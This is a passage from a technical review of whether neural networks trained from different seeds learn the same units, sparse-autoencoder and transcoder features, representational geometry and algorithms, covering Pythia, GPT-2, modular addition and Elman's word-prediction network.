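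Wang and colleagues compared overall layouts, which allows for shifts like this. Comparing cluster assignments is stricter, because every input must fall on the same side of every boundary. Inconsistent assignments can mean that the networks arrange their inputs differently, that the data have no clear gaps, or that the algorithm, like Louvain, makes random choices. Li and colleagues found that the randomly chosen starting centres in k-means made some of their clusters much larger than others.

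Nearest neighbours can be used to compare layouts without drawing boundaries. Shi and colleagues checked how often two models agree on which inputs are closest to each other, using between 256 and 16,384 captioned photographs. With more photographs, each one's nearest neighbours are more similar to it, so agreement requires finer distinctions. Judging by the median trends, overlap fell by about 90 per cent over this range when one model processed images and the other text. It fell by nearly 60 per cent between different image models, but by only about 4 per cent for four pairs of Pythia-410M models trained from different seeds. Whatever agreement these language models have therefore extends to fine distinctions.

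### The results by level of recurrence

The table sorts these results by what recurs. Attention heads are under level two because each head is a group of units, even though Bali and colleagues matched the heads one by one.

| Level | What recurs | What does not, or remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Single units | 83% of first-layer units in image classifiers have a partner above 0.5 (Li and colleagues); about 6% of hidden units in GPT-2 Small pass the chance-corrected test (Nandan and colleagues) | 92% of fourth-layer units in the image classifiers have no such partner; matched residual-stream units correlate at only 0.30 between two seeds (de Varda and colleagues) |
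| 2. Groups and subspaces | Small groups of units predict each other in the first two layers of image classifiers; heads with the same roles appear in all four small language models (Wang and colleagues) | Deeper layers of the image classifiers; attention heads in middle layers (Bali and colleagues); the number of heads per role |
| 3. Arrangement of inputs | The overall layout in four small language models; neighbour overlap that holds at fine scales in Pythia-410M (Shi and colleagues) | How much of the shared layout comes from the training text; whether clusters drawn on it would agree |

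The percentages are not directly comparable, since a correlation above 0.5 is much easier to reach than a score above 0.5 after subtracting a baseline. There is least evidence about groups of units, because none of these studies clustered each network's units separately and then checked whether the same groups had formed. Li and colleagues came closest, but they clustered the units of two networks together. The attention heads are also groups of units, but they were defined before training began.

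## Retraining the feature dictionary while the network stays fixed

Single units may recur so rarely because they are the wrong parts to look for. Many units in language models are active in several unrelated contexts, a property called polysemanticity, so no simple description fits them. Researchers have therefore tried to describe a layer's activations using learned features, hoping that each feature would have a single meaning. But these features are also learned in a training run with its own random seed, so they too may differ from one run to the next.

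### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes the list of activations h from one layer of a trained network, converts it into a much longer list of feature activations z, and uses z to rebuild the original list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of W_enc is the encoder direction of one feature, the weights that determine when the feature is active. Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one feature, the pattern of unit activations that the feature adds when active. The function σ sets most feature activations to zero. In the TopK version, which most of the studies below use, σ keeps only the k largest. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², and some versions add a penalty on z to keep most features inactive. The full set of features is called a dictionary.

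Suppose a layer has two units and a dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder and decoder both use these directions, without biases, and k is 1. If the units' activations are (3, 4), the three features receive totals of 3, 4 and 5. Only the third stays active, and it rebuilds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) exactly, so one feature describes a pattern across both units. If the activations are (3, 1), the totals are 3, 1 and 2.6. Only the first feature stays active, and it rebuilds (3, 0), with a squared error of 1.

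In the experiments below, researchers train several dictionaries from different seeds on the activations of one fixed language model, so any disagreement between the dictionaries comes from how they were trained. If the dictionaries agree, the method finds the same features in this network each time, but a retrained network might still have different ones. Keeping the network fixed also makes it easier to match features across dictionaries. All the dictionaries describe the same units, so one can compare two features by the cosine similarity of their directions.

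### Two dictionaries for one network

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether there is a single list of every feature a model uses, which some researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would eventually produce. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the output of one block of hidden units in Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They found the best one-to-one pairing between the two dictionaries' features twice, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

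Only 42 per cent of the features met this standard, compared with 30 per cent for dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so matched features can differ quite a lot. The threshold is still far above chance, because Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions at this point, and the best match for a given direction among 32,768 random ones would typically have a cosine of about 0.15.

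Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries and found that about 35 per cent of features appeared in only one of the nine. If every feature had the same 42 per cent chance of appearing in any other dictionary, only about 1 per cent would appear in none of the other eight. Some features must therefore recur much more often than others.

Features without a close match in the other dictionary can still be interpretable. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its assigned partner had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. Given this description of the feature, a language model could tell which passages activated it with about 87 per cent accuracy. A single training run therefore misses some features that people would find meaningful.

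In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, Paulo and Belrose attributed the disagreement to the training error's many local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. Different starting weights can lead to different optima. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

### Features that almost always or almost never recur

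Nine dictionaries give only a rough estimate of how often a particular feature recurs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream of GPT-2 after layer 7. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original feature's. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries.

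They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries and unstable if it recurred in at most 5 per cent. They found that 52 per cent of features were stable and 10 per cent unstable. The other 38 per cent must have recurred at an average rate of roughly 60 per cent to give the overall average of 75 per cent.

Unstable features often respond to fragments such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often respond to constructions such as "so as to". A language model wrote a short explanation of each feature from examples of text that activated it. Among reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of those for unstable features and 11 per cent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 per cent respectively.

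Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much stable and unstable features matter by setting some feature activations to zero and rebuilding the layer's activations from the rest. They measured the accuracy of the result, then inserted it into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Unstable features are active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable features, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one.

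Removing unstable features had little effect on either measure, while removing far fewer stable features did much more damage. Differences in how often the features are active can't explain this, because four average unstable features together are active about 1.6 times as often as one average stable feature. However, the test did not match the features by activation strength, and stable features are more likely to have very large activations, which may account for part of the difference.

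### A shared subspace with different features

Unstable features could be noise, or they could be different ways of describing the same part of the activation space. To distinguish these possibilities, Gerasimov and colleagues first measured how many dimensions the features occupy, using the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the i-th singular value of the matrix of decoder directions, divided by the sum of all the singular values. Each singular value measures how much the directions extend along one axis. The effective rank is 4 if four singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and close to 1 if one is much larger than the others. The table compares sets with the same number of features in the 768-dimensional residual stream.

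| Share of other dictionaries in which the features recur | Effective rank divided by 768 | Approximate effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| at most 1% | 0.587 | 450 |
| at most 5% | 0.649 | 500 |
| at least 95% | 0.808 | 620 |
| at least 99% | 0.804 | 620 |

Unstable features occupy 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, which is fewer than stable features occupy but still a large subspace. The main directions of the unstable features in one dictionary also approximated the unstable features in the others well. When many directions are included, that alone is weak evidence of a shared subspace, since even a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65 per cent of the squared length of a typical direction.

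In a second, more convincing test, the researchers trained a simple classifier on one dictionary to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions, then applied it to another dictionary. It worked almost as well there, with an F1 score of about 0.7. F1 combines the share of unstable features that the classifier found with the share of its "unstable" labels that were correct. Labelling every feature unstable would score only about 0.2. Unstable features therefore tend to lie in the same region of the space in different dictionaries, even though their individual directions change.

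To test whether a shared subspace could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, while the other 20 lay in one plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features corresponding to the other 20 had a reappearance rate of about 0.25.

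However, rotation within the plane is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Every direction in a plane is within 45 degrees of one of four perpendicular arms, which is close enough to count as a match, so nearly all the learned features would have found a partner if they had been spread around the plane. Many probably also mixed in directions from outside it. The simulation shows that crowding features into a small subspace can make them unstable, but it does not establish that this happens in GPT-2.

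Some evidence also suggests that groups of features recur when single features do not. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on the output weights of Qwen3.5-2B, where each vocabulary token has its own list of weights. For a pair of words such as "bug" and "insect", they took the features that most favoured each word and collected the tokens most strongly associated with those features. A third dictionary recovered 72 to 75 per cent of the tokens on which two others agreed, while a nearest-neighbour method recovered 43 to 49 per cent. This test is relatively easy because it includes only tokens that two runs had already found, and the full groups varied more. One feature's tokens were often divided among several features in another dictionary. Li and colleagues suggested something similar about separate networks, which they thought use different numbers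 of units for the same role.

### How the stable share depends on the settings

Two studies from autumn 2026 show how much these percentages can vary. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues) changes k, the number of features active at once, in dictionaries for Pythia-70M. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg) compares dictionaries with different total numbers of features, or widths, for a Gemini model that turns texts into lists of numbers. The table also includes the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues.

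| Model | Features | k | A feature must recur in | Share that does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 64 | both of two other runs | 64.2% |
| Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 128 | both of two other runs | 55.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 256 | both of two other runs | 3.4% |
| Gemini embeddings | 512 | 32 | one other run | 91.8% |
| Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 32 | one other run | 87.0% |
| Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 64 | one other run | 54.5% |
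| GPT-2 | 16,384 | 32 | at least 95% of other runs | 61.9% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | 64 | at least 95% of other runs | 52.2% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | 80 | at least 95% of other runs | 49.9% |

The rows for different models are not comparable, because the tests differ in strictness. A feature with a reappearance rate of 0.8 has an 80 per cent chance of recurring in one other run and a 64 per cent chance of recurring in two other runs. It has almost no chance of recurring in 95 per cent of many runs.

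Within each model, dictionaries with a higher k have a lower share of stable features. The sharp drop at k = 256 is partly due to dead features, since 69 per cent of that dictionary's features were never active on the test text. But even among the active features, only about 16 per cent were stable. When Lim and colleagues used a lower matching threshold chosen for each k, the dictionaries with k = 256 still matched far less well than the others.

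The effect of width is less clear. In the Gemini dictionaries, k doubled at the largest width, so the drop to 54.5 per cent cannot be attributed to width alone. Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement between wider dictionaries. But in further GPT-2 runs by Gerasimov and colleagues, increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 features lowered the stable share in layer 7 only from 44.7 to 43.2 per cent. In layer 4 of Pythia-160M, the stable share rose from 42 to 63 per cent.

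The number of shared features can grow even as the percentage falls. The Gemini dictionaries had 470 matches at the smallest width, 3,564 at the middle one and 17,856 at the largest. Peng and colleagues argue that activations are built from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger dictionaries recover the common ones first and then progressively rarer ones. In support, they found that about 73 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger one. Their account explains why common features persist, but the many unmatched features in wide dictionaries could be rare basic features or artefacts of training.

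Longer training reduced the share of unstable features in the GPT-2 dictionaries, but the share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. Replacing TopK with a penalty on feature activations nearly eliminated unstable features, but reduced the variance explained from 89 to 83 per cent at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from several runs, kept those that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, although some of its features became less reproducible during the extra training.

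### Predicting recurrence from a single run

Training dozens of dictionaries takes a lot of computation, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict which features are stable from a single dictionary. The best single measure was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82 per cent of the time. How often a feature was active distinguished the stable feature from the unstable one in 61 per cent of such pairs, and a combination of six measures did so in 87 per cent.

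Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to offer many interchangeable directions. Crowded features might simply be more likely to have something nearby in the other dictionary, so the team compared the activations of matched features. These were active on much the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. Agreement was highest for the most crowded features, so most matched pairs seem to be the same feature.

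This seems to conflict with the idea that features become unstable when they share a small subspace, but the two findings may be compatible. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, stable features outnumbered unstable ones by about five to one but occupied at most about one and a half times as many dimensions, so the stable features are probably packed more densely.

Lim and colleagues used the same text in the same order for every run, which probably made the dictionaries easier to match. Stability might be lower if the order changed too. Two features that are active on the same tokens may still affect the model differently, and the researchers did not test this by intervention.

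### Transcoder features that are single units

A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts the output of a block of hidden units from the block's input rather than reconstructing the activations it receives. The transcoder's features are meant to replace the units in an explanation of what the block computes.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many of these features are close copies of the units they were supposed to replace. They compared each feature's encoder direction with a unit's incoming weights, and its decoder direction with the same unit's outgoing weights. If both cosine similarities were high, typically above 0.6 or 0.7, they classed the feature as a copy of that unit. They treated each sign separately because the units in these models can have positive or negative activations.

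They then trained pairs of transcoders from different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and looked for features that recurred with encoder and decoder cosine similarities above 0.7.

| Features in the transcoder | Shared between seeds | Shared features that copy a unit | Copies as a share of shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 67% |
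| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 48% |

Except at the largest width, most shared features are copies of units. In the smallest transcoder, about 94 per cent of the copies recurred, compared with about 9 per cent of the other features. The units are fixed parts of the model, so training a transcoder from different starting points can find the same ones.

Many of the other features changed little during training. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, their encoder directions still had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting values, while the median for copies of units was close to zero. Some of the disagreement between seeds therefore remains from the random starting weights. In another type of transcoder, most active features moved well away from their starting directions, so this explanation does not apply equally to every method.

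These results are a reason to study units directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active units at each token and added a learned linear correction. This preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the block's output less accurately. A unit's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature, while its weaker activations were more mixed.

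Transcoders detected specific two-word phrases better than single units did. The best transcoder feature was most active on the target phrase in about 76 per cent of cases, while single units almost never were. Copies of units were also much rarer in early layers, so the case for units is strongest in later layers.

A feature that recurs across dictionaries for one network may still not recur in other networks. Only about one in eighteen hidden units in GPT-2 Small had a close counterpart in retrained models, so a feature that copies a unit could appear in every transcoder for one network and in none for another. Finding out how often this happens would require training transcoders on several retrained copies of a model and matching their features by the tokens that activate them, since the feature directions would not share the same axes.

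## Theory: why equally good networks can be organized differently

Retrained copies of a model are hard to compare because the task does not require them to represent inputs along the same axes. The simplest way to change a hidden layer without changing the output is to reorder its units. In some networks, one can also mix the units' activations or stretch the distances between the hidden representations of different inputs. Theorists have begun to work out which of these variations training eliminates.

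### Rotating and stretching a hidden layer

The freedom is easiest to see in a two-layer linear network, whose hidden units pass on their totals without a fixed curve. If W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it, the hidden activations are h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix R,

W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)

Replacing W₁ with RW₁ changes the hidden activations from h to Rh. Replacing W₂ with W₂R⁻¹ undoes this change, so the output stays the same for every input.

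Suppose a layer has two units and three inputs, A, B and C.

| | Original | Rotated by 45 degrees | First axis doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations for A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Activations for B | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (2, 0) |
| Activations for C | (0, 1.5) | (−1.06, 1.06) | (0, 1.5) |
| Distance from A to B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Distance from A to C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Output weights | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0.5, 1) |
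| Outputs for A, B and C | 0, 1, 1.5 | 0, 1, 1.5 | 0, 1, 1.5 |

Originally, the first unit responds only to B and the second only to C. After the rotation, both units respond to both inputs, but every distance stays the same, so clustering the inputs gives the same tree. The rotation also changes how each unit affects the output. Switching off the first unit changes the answer for B in the original network but has no effect in the rotated one, because the unit's output weight there is zero.

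Stretching changes the input clusters too. Doubling the first axis changes A's nearest neighbour from B to C, so a clustering algorithm would begin with a different merge. Recurrence at level three can therefore fail even between networks that compute exactly the same function.

### What limits the freedom

Most networks apply a fixed curve to each unit separately, which rules out most rotations. Suppose two ReLU units receive totals of 1 and −1, so their activations are 1 and 0. If we rotate the totals by 45 degrees first, they become 1.41 and 0, and ReLU leaves them unchanged. Rotating back then gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so the next layer receives different input. A ReLU unit can still be stretched along its own axis, and the doubled network in the table would work equally well with ReLU units.

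Penalties on large weights limit stretching. Suppose a signal passes through one hidden unit with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, and the task requires ab = 4. The weights 2 and 2 have a sum of squares of 8, while 1 and 4 have a sum of 17, so a penalty on squared weights favours the balanced pair. Random errors in the weights also favour it, because when the errors are small, independent and equal in variance, the variance of the product is roughly proportional to a² + b². But rotating a linear layer leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so neither the penalty nor the errors favour any particular set of hidden units.

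Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, extended this reasoning to every minimum-error solution of a two-layer linear network. They grouped the solutions by which other quantities each one minimises, measuring the size of those quantities by the sum of squares.

| What the solution minimises besides the training error | Similarities among inputs in the hidden layer |
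|---|---|
| Nothing | almost arbitrary |
| The size of the overall map W₂W₁ | almost arbitrary |
| The size of the hidden activations and output weights | fixed by the training data |
| The size of both sets of weights | fixed by the training data |

In the last two cases, only rotations and reflections remain free. But the similarities generally differ between these two cases, so they can differ between two networks that compute the same function, even if the data fully determine the layout of each.

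To show how much freedom the first two cases leave, Braun and colleagues took a network that had to place items in a hierarchy and chose weights that made its hidden activations trace the shape of an elephant while keeping its outputs correct. They then altered a trained ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units so that its activations for 1,024 images of digits formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels stayed the same for the whole training set. Correct outputs alone therefore do not rule out such layouts, although ordinary training is very unlikely to produce them.

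Good performance on new data does not determine the similarities either, nor does robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does, because the solutions in the third row are the only ones that minimise the expected error under such noise. NETtalk kept working when Sejnowski and Rosenberg added noise to its weights. But a network can tolerate noise without being the least sensitive solution, so the theorem does not explain why NETtalk's three trees agreed.

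Similarity between trained networks may also come from their architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters using centred kernel alignment. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so training made the models less alike by this measure. A high score between two trained models is therefore weak evidence that the task forced them into the same layout.

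### How the starting weights can persist

Braun and colleagues described which solutions exist, without assuming a training method. Shi and colleagues studied which solutions training reaches in a linear autoencoder (a linear network that learns to reproduce its input). They proved that if training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, the matrix EEᵀ − WᵀW never changes, where E holds the weights into the hidden layer and W holds the weights out of it.

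With a single hidden unit, this constant is e² − w², and perfect reproduction requires ew = 1. A run that starts with e² − w² = 1.5 must finish with e² = 2 and w² = 0.5, while a run that starts at −1.5 must finish with e² = 0.5 and w² = 2. Both reproduce the input perfectly, but the first has hidden activations twice as large. In a layer with several units, imbalances like these stretch some directions more than others. They come from the starting weights, so more training data cannot remove them.

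Weight decay and forcing the two layers to share their weights both remove the imbalance, and starting from very small weights keeps it close to zero. Shi and colleagues simulated training without any of these measures and compared 48 pairs of runs at each of several training-set sizes. No pair agreed on distances or on nearest neighbours within the tolerances they had set in advance, and neither did any of 500 pairs trained with unlimited data. With any one of the three measures, pairs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples. At these sizes, the subspace recurred reliably under every training method.

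A small stretch does not always change an input's neighbours. In the example above, B remains A's nearest neighbour until the first axis is stretched by a factor of 1.5. Shi and colleagues proved a general version of this condition, but at ten neighbours per input it guaranteed agreement for at most 4.7 per cent of the inputs in their image networks. In practice, neighbours were much more stable. The researchers had predicted unreliable agreement without weight decay, but all 96 pairs of networks trained on 250,000 images agreed on neighbours within the tolerance. The starting weights did leave a measurable difference in distances, but they affected neighbours less than the theory predicted. Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, created a larger difference in distances.

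A second theorem compares two common objectives in a simplified model of contrastive learning, which teaches a network which inputs belong together. Under both objectives, the distances between inputs have the same order but different sizes. A squared distance D under one becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) under the other, where t is a constant of the model. Single linkage would therefore merge the inputs in the same order, but cutting both trees at the same height could give different clusters. Two runs with the same objective come to agree on the distances themselves as the amount of data grows. The prediction for different objectives failed in real image networks, where all 64 pairs disagreed even on nearest neighbours.

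### When one unit recovers one variable

These results do not explain why single units sometimes recur. To address this question, Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, assume that latent variables, such as an object's size or position, underlie each input and that the input determines them exactly. They also assume that each label's score is a weighted sum of these variables, that the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and that training finds the best possible network. What this network recovers depends on whether it has enough hidden units for the independent combinations of variables that affect the labels.

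| Hidden units | Further conditions | What the best network recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than needed | none of note | usually a nonlinear distortion of the variables |
| At least as many as needed | none | weighted mixtures of the variables |
| Exactly one per variable | non-negative variables and activations, weak activations preferred | one variable per unit |
| At least as many as needed | few variables active at once, and distinguishable after mixing | mixtures that sparse coding can separate |

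In the second row, any surplus dimensions can contain anything that does not affect the output. The third row is the only one in which single units must recur, up to their order and scale. This case also requires the variables to be independent within each class, each with an exponential distribution, and their overall uncertainty to be the same in every class. The total variance within classes must also be fixed, since otherwise the network could weaken its activations just by scaling them down.

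A small calculation shows why non-negative activations favour unmixed units. If two independent variables have exponential distributions with a mean of 1, a unit that adds them with weights a and b has a variance of a² + b² and a mean squared activation of 2a² + 2b² + 2ab. With the variance fixed at 1, a unit that represents one variable has a mean squared activation of 2, while an equal mixture has 3 because the 2ab term adds 1. A negative weight would reduce the mean squared activation, but it would also make some activations negative, which would violate the theorem's non-negativity condition.

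In simulations with five latent variables and five ReLU units, the outcome depended on the optimiser as well as on what the best solution was. Zhou and Klindt trained networks from ten random seeds for a million updates. Without weight decay, only three networks reached a correlation of at least 0.90 between units and their matched variables. With the strongest weight decay, all ten did. Some assumptions were unnecessary in practice. With weight decay, the correlation reached 0.97 even when units could be negative. But giving the latent variables random signs reduced it to 0.05.

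Zhou and Klindt also tested a prediction on real systems, whose latent variables are unknown. If interpretable units have each recovered one variable, they should be easier to match with units in other systems. In four image models, units with higher interpretability scores had closer matches in all 12 comparisons of one model with another. The pattern was weaker in GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama, which they tested on single words. In recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques, the correlations between interpretability and closeness of match were 0.158 and 0.135, and neither was statistically significant.

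These comparisons are between different models rather than the same model trained from different seeds, and the matching score isn't corrected for chance. The results are consistent with the theory but don't test its conditions. Units with simple responses might be easier both to interpret and to match for some other reason.

Language models are known to meet few of the conditions. Their last step usually has the right form, multiplying the final activations by a matrix and applying softmax. Developers also often use weight decay. But the theorems require texts to determine continuous variables exactly, which a finite set of possible texts cannot do. Residual-stream activations can be negative, and nobody knows how many latent variables next-word prediction needs. Zhou and Klindt acknowledge that their assumptions rarely hold exactly in real data. Shi and colleagues left tests of their learning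 theorems on pretrained models to future work.

### Do two seeds differ by a rotation?

If training fixes the distances but leaves rotations free, one fitted rotation should be enough to align two networks trained from different seeds. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* cites related work that aligned the word vectors of different languages with a distance-preserving map. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes the stronger claim that separately trained transformers learn the same features in residual streams that differ by a rotation.

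McCann trained sparse autoencoders on one seed of Pythia-70M and applied them to eight others, scoring them by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average. Without correction, the mean score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across positions in the network and was negative in the later layers. A single rotation, fitted to one batch of activations, raised the mean score to between 0.85 and 0.99. A small transformer trained on bracket matching gave similar results.

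However, high explained variance does not require the same features. In the bracket network, an autoencoder explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. It explained only slightly more, 0.97 to 0.99, in activations from other seeds after rotation. The rotation could therefore produce most of the improvement by lining up the main directions of variation.

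Comparing when features are active is a more direct test. Before rotation, the activations of a feature in two Pythia seeds were almost uncorrelated. After rotation, the average correlation was 0.25 to 0.44, and 15 to 51 per cent of features exceeded 0.5, depending on the layer. Rotation thus recovers a substantial part of what the features respond to, but much still differs between seeds.

McCann also argues that the fitted rotations are indistinguishable from random ones. Two of the tests, which use the rotation's distance from no rotation and its eigenvalues, would give nearly the same results if the units had only been reordered. In a third, more informative test, the closest reordering of the units came only about 7 per cent nearer to the fitted rotation, as expected for a random rotation. This suggests that single residual-stream units recur little, if at all, which is consistent with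 the advantage of only 0.02 that de Varda and colleagues found for the original units.

One result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. The decoder directions of separately trained autoencoders matched across Pythia seeds before any correction, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers. McCann concludes that the decoders match while the encoders read from rotated axes. But if the axes of two networks are unrelated, their decoder directions should not match so closely. If the autoencoders started from the same random weights and kept much of them, their decoder directions could match even if the networks had nothing in common.

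The weights also remained different. In the bracket network, even the best alignment left an error more than 250 times the threshold McCann had set. McCann also tested steering vectors, which are added to a network's activations to change its output. These vectors transferred badly without a rotation, but McCann reports no experiment showing that they transfer well with one. The largest model had 71 million parameters, so the claim is untested for models of the size now in use.

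### Networks whose algorithm can be read

In small mathematical tasks, researchers can work out nearly all of a network's computation and check whether networks differ in details or in the algorithm. A common example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 10 gives 6. Trained networks place each number a at the angle 2πfa/n on a circle, where n is the size of the clock (12 in this example) and f is a whole number called the frequency. They usually use several frequencies, each with its own group of hidden units.

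*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) described two algorithms. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points. The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the points. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards 9, and the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3. Both pairs add up to 6 on the clock. Since 3 and 9 are on the same line through the centre, the line identifies the answer. Finding the line requires only an absolute value, which ReLU units compute easily. The study linked the choice of algorithm mainly to how the network's attention worked. If that is right, similar networks trained on the same data could learn quite different algorithms.

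Later studies grouped the units by frequency and found much less difference. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both types of network approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which combines partial clues into one answer. For example, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. In a network for n = 59, the units with frequency 15 respond about every four numbers (59/15). They narrow the answer to a set of candidates, and groups with other frequencies narrow it further.

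Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, explained why the groups look alike even when their units do not. Before its fixed curve, a typical first-layer unit computes cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θᵦ + φ), where θₐ and θᵦ are the angles of the two numbers and φ is a phase specific to that unit. This equals

cos φ (cos θₐ + cos θᵦ) − sin φ (sin θₐ + sin θᵦ)

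Every unit in the group is therefore a mixture of the same two quantities. Retraining can change every unit's phase, so that none has an exact counterpart in the retrained network, but the group still spans the same plane.

In the Clock and Pizza networks they took from the original study, two directions accounted for more than 99 per cent of a group's variance. Both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which the 2023 study had treated as a sign of the Pizza algorithm. Architecture still made some difference, since a network that received the two numbers side by side needed four directions because its units had separate phases for each number.

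The frequencies can vary, and this changes which numbers are neighbours. On a circle of 59 numbers with frequency 1, the neighbours of 5 are 4 and 6. With frequency 2, they are 34 and 35. Clustering the inputs could therefore give different groups for two networks that use the same algorithm.

Research on group multiplication followed a similar course. In one example of the task, a network is given two rearrangements of five objects and must find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 possible answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks do this with representations, which assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. In that account, all networks use the same kind of algorithm, but the random seed influences which representations they learn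 and how many.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) studied the same task and found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is just 1 or −1. It argued that the networks instead track cosets, sets of rearrangements that share a property such as moving the first object to third place. If one rearrangement does this and the next moves whatever is third to second place, the first object ends up second. Enough facts of this kind determine the answer. Much of the evidence for the earlier account fits this one equally well.

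Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) combined the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that the matrices rearrange the vectors in a small set, and that each unit corresponds to a pair of these vectors. Several units often share a pair, but their combined contribution is the same for every pair. The number of units per role can therefore vary without changing the computation, much as Li and colleagues suspected in image classifiers.

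Wu and colleagues also used their explanation to calculate guaranteed minimum accuracies from the weights. They could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects, while the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantees. This suggests that networks trained from different seeds differ in their representations and unit counts but often share an algorithm. The networks without a strong guarantee may follow the same algorithm less exactly, or do something not covered by the explanation.

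## Comparing clusters with linguistic categories

Researchers compare clusters in language networks with categories that linguists already use, such as noun, plural and subject. They do this because they cannot specify exactly what language requires, as they can for modular addition, where they can check an explanation against the weights. A match makes a cluster easier to describe, but it may come from the text or the scoring method, and untrained networks can also produce some matches.

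### Nouns and verbs in a network that predicts words

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a network to predict the next word in a stream of short sentences. A program built 10,000 two- and three-word sentences from 29 words and 16 templates, such as a human noun followed by a verb of eating and a food noun. Each word had its own input unit, so nothing in the input marked "cat" and "mouse" as similar. The network had 150 hidden units and received their previous activations along with each new word, which gave it a memory of the preceding words.

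After training, Elman averaged the hidden activations over all occurrences of each word and clustered the 29 averages. The top division of the tree separated nouns from verbs. Lower branches split the verbs by whether they require, allow or exclude a direct object. They split the nouns into animate and inanimate, with smaller branches for people, large animals, small animals, breakable things and food.

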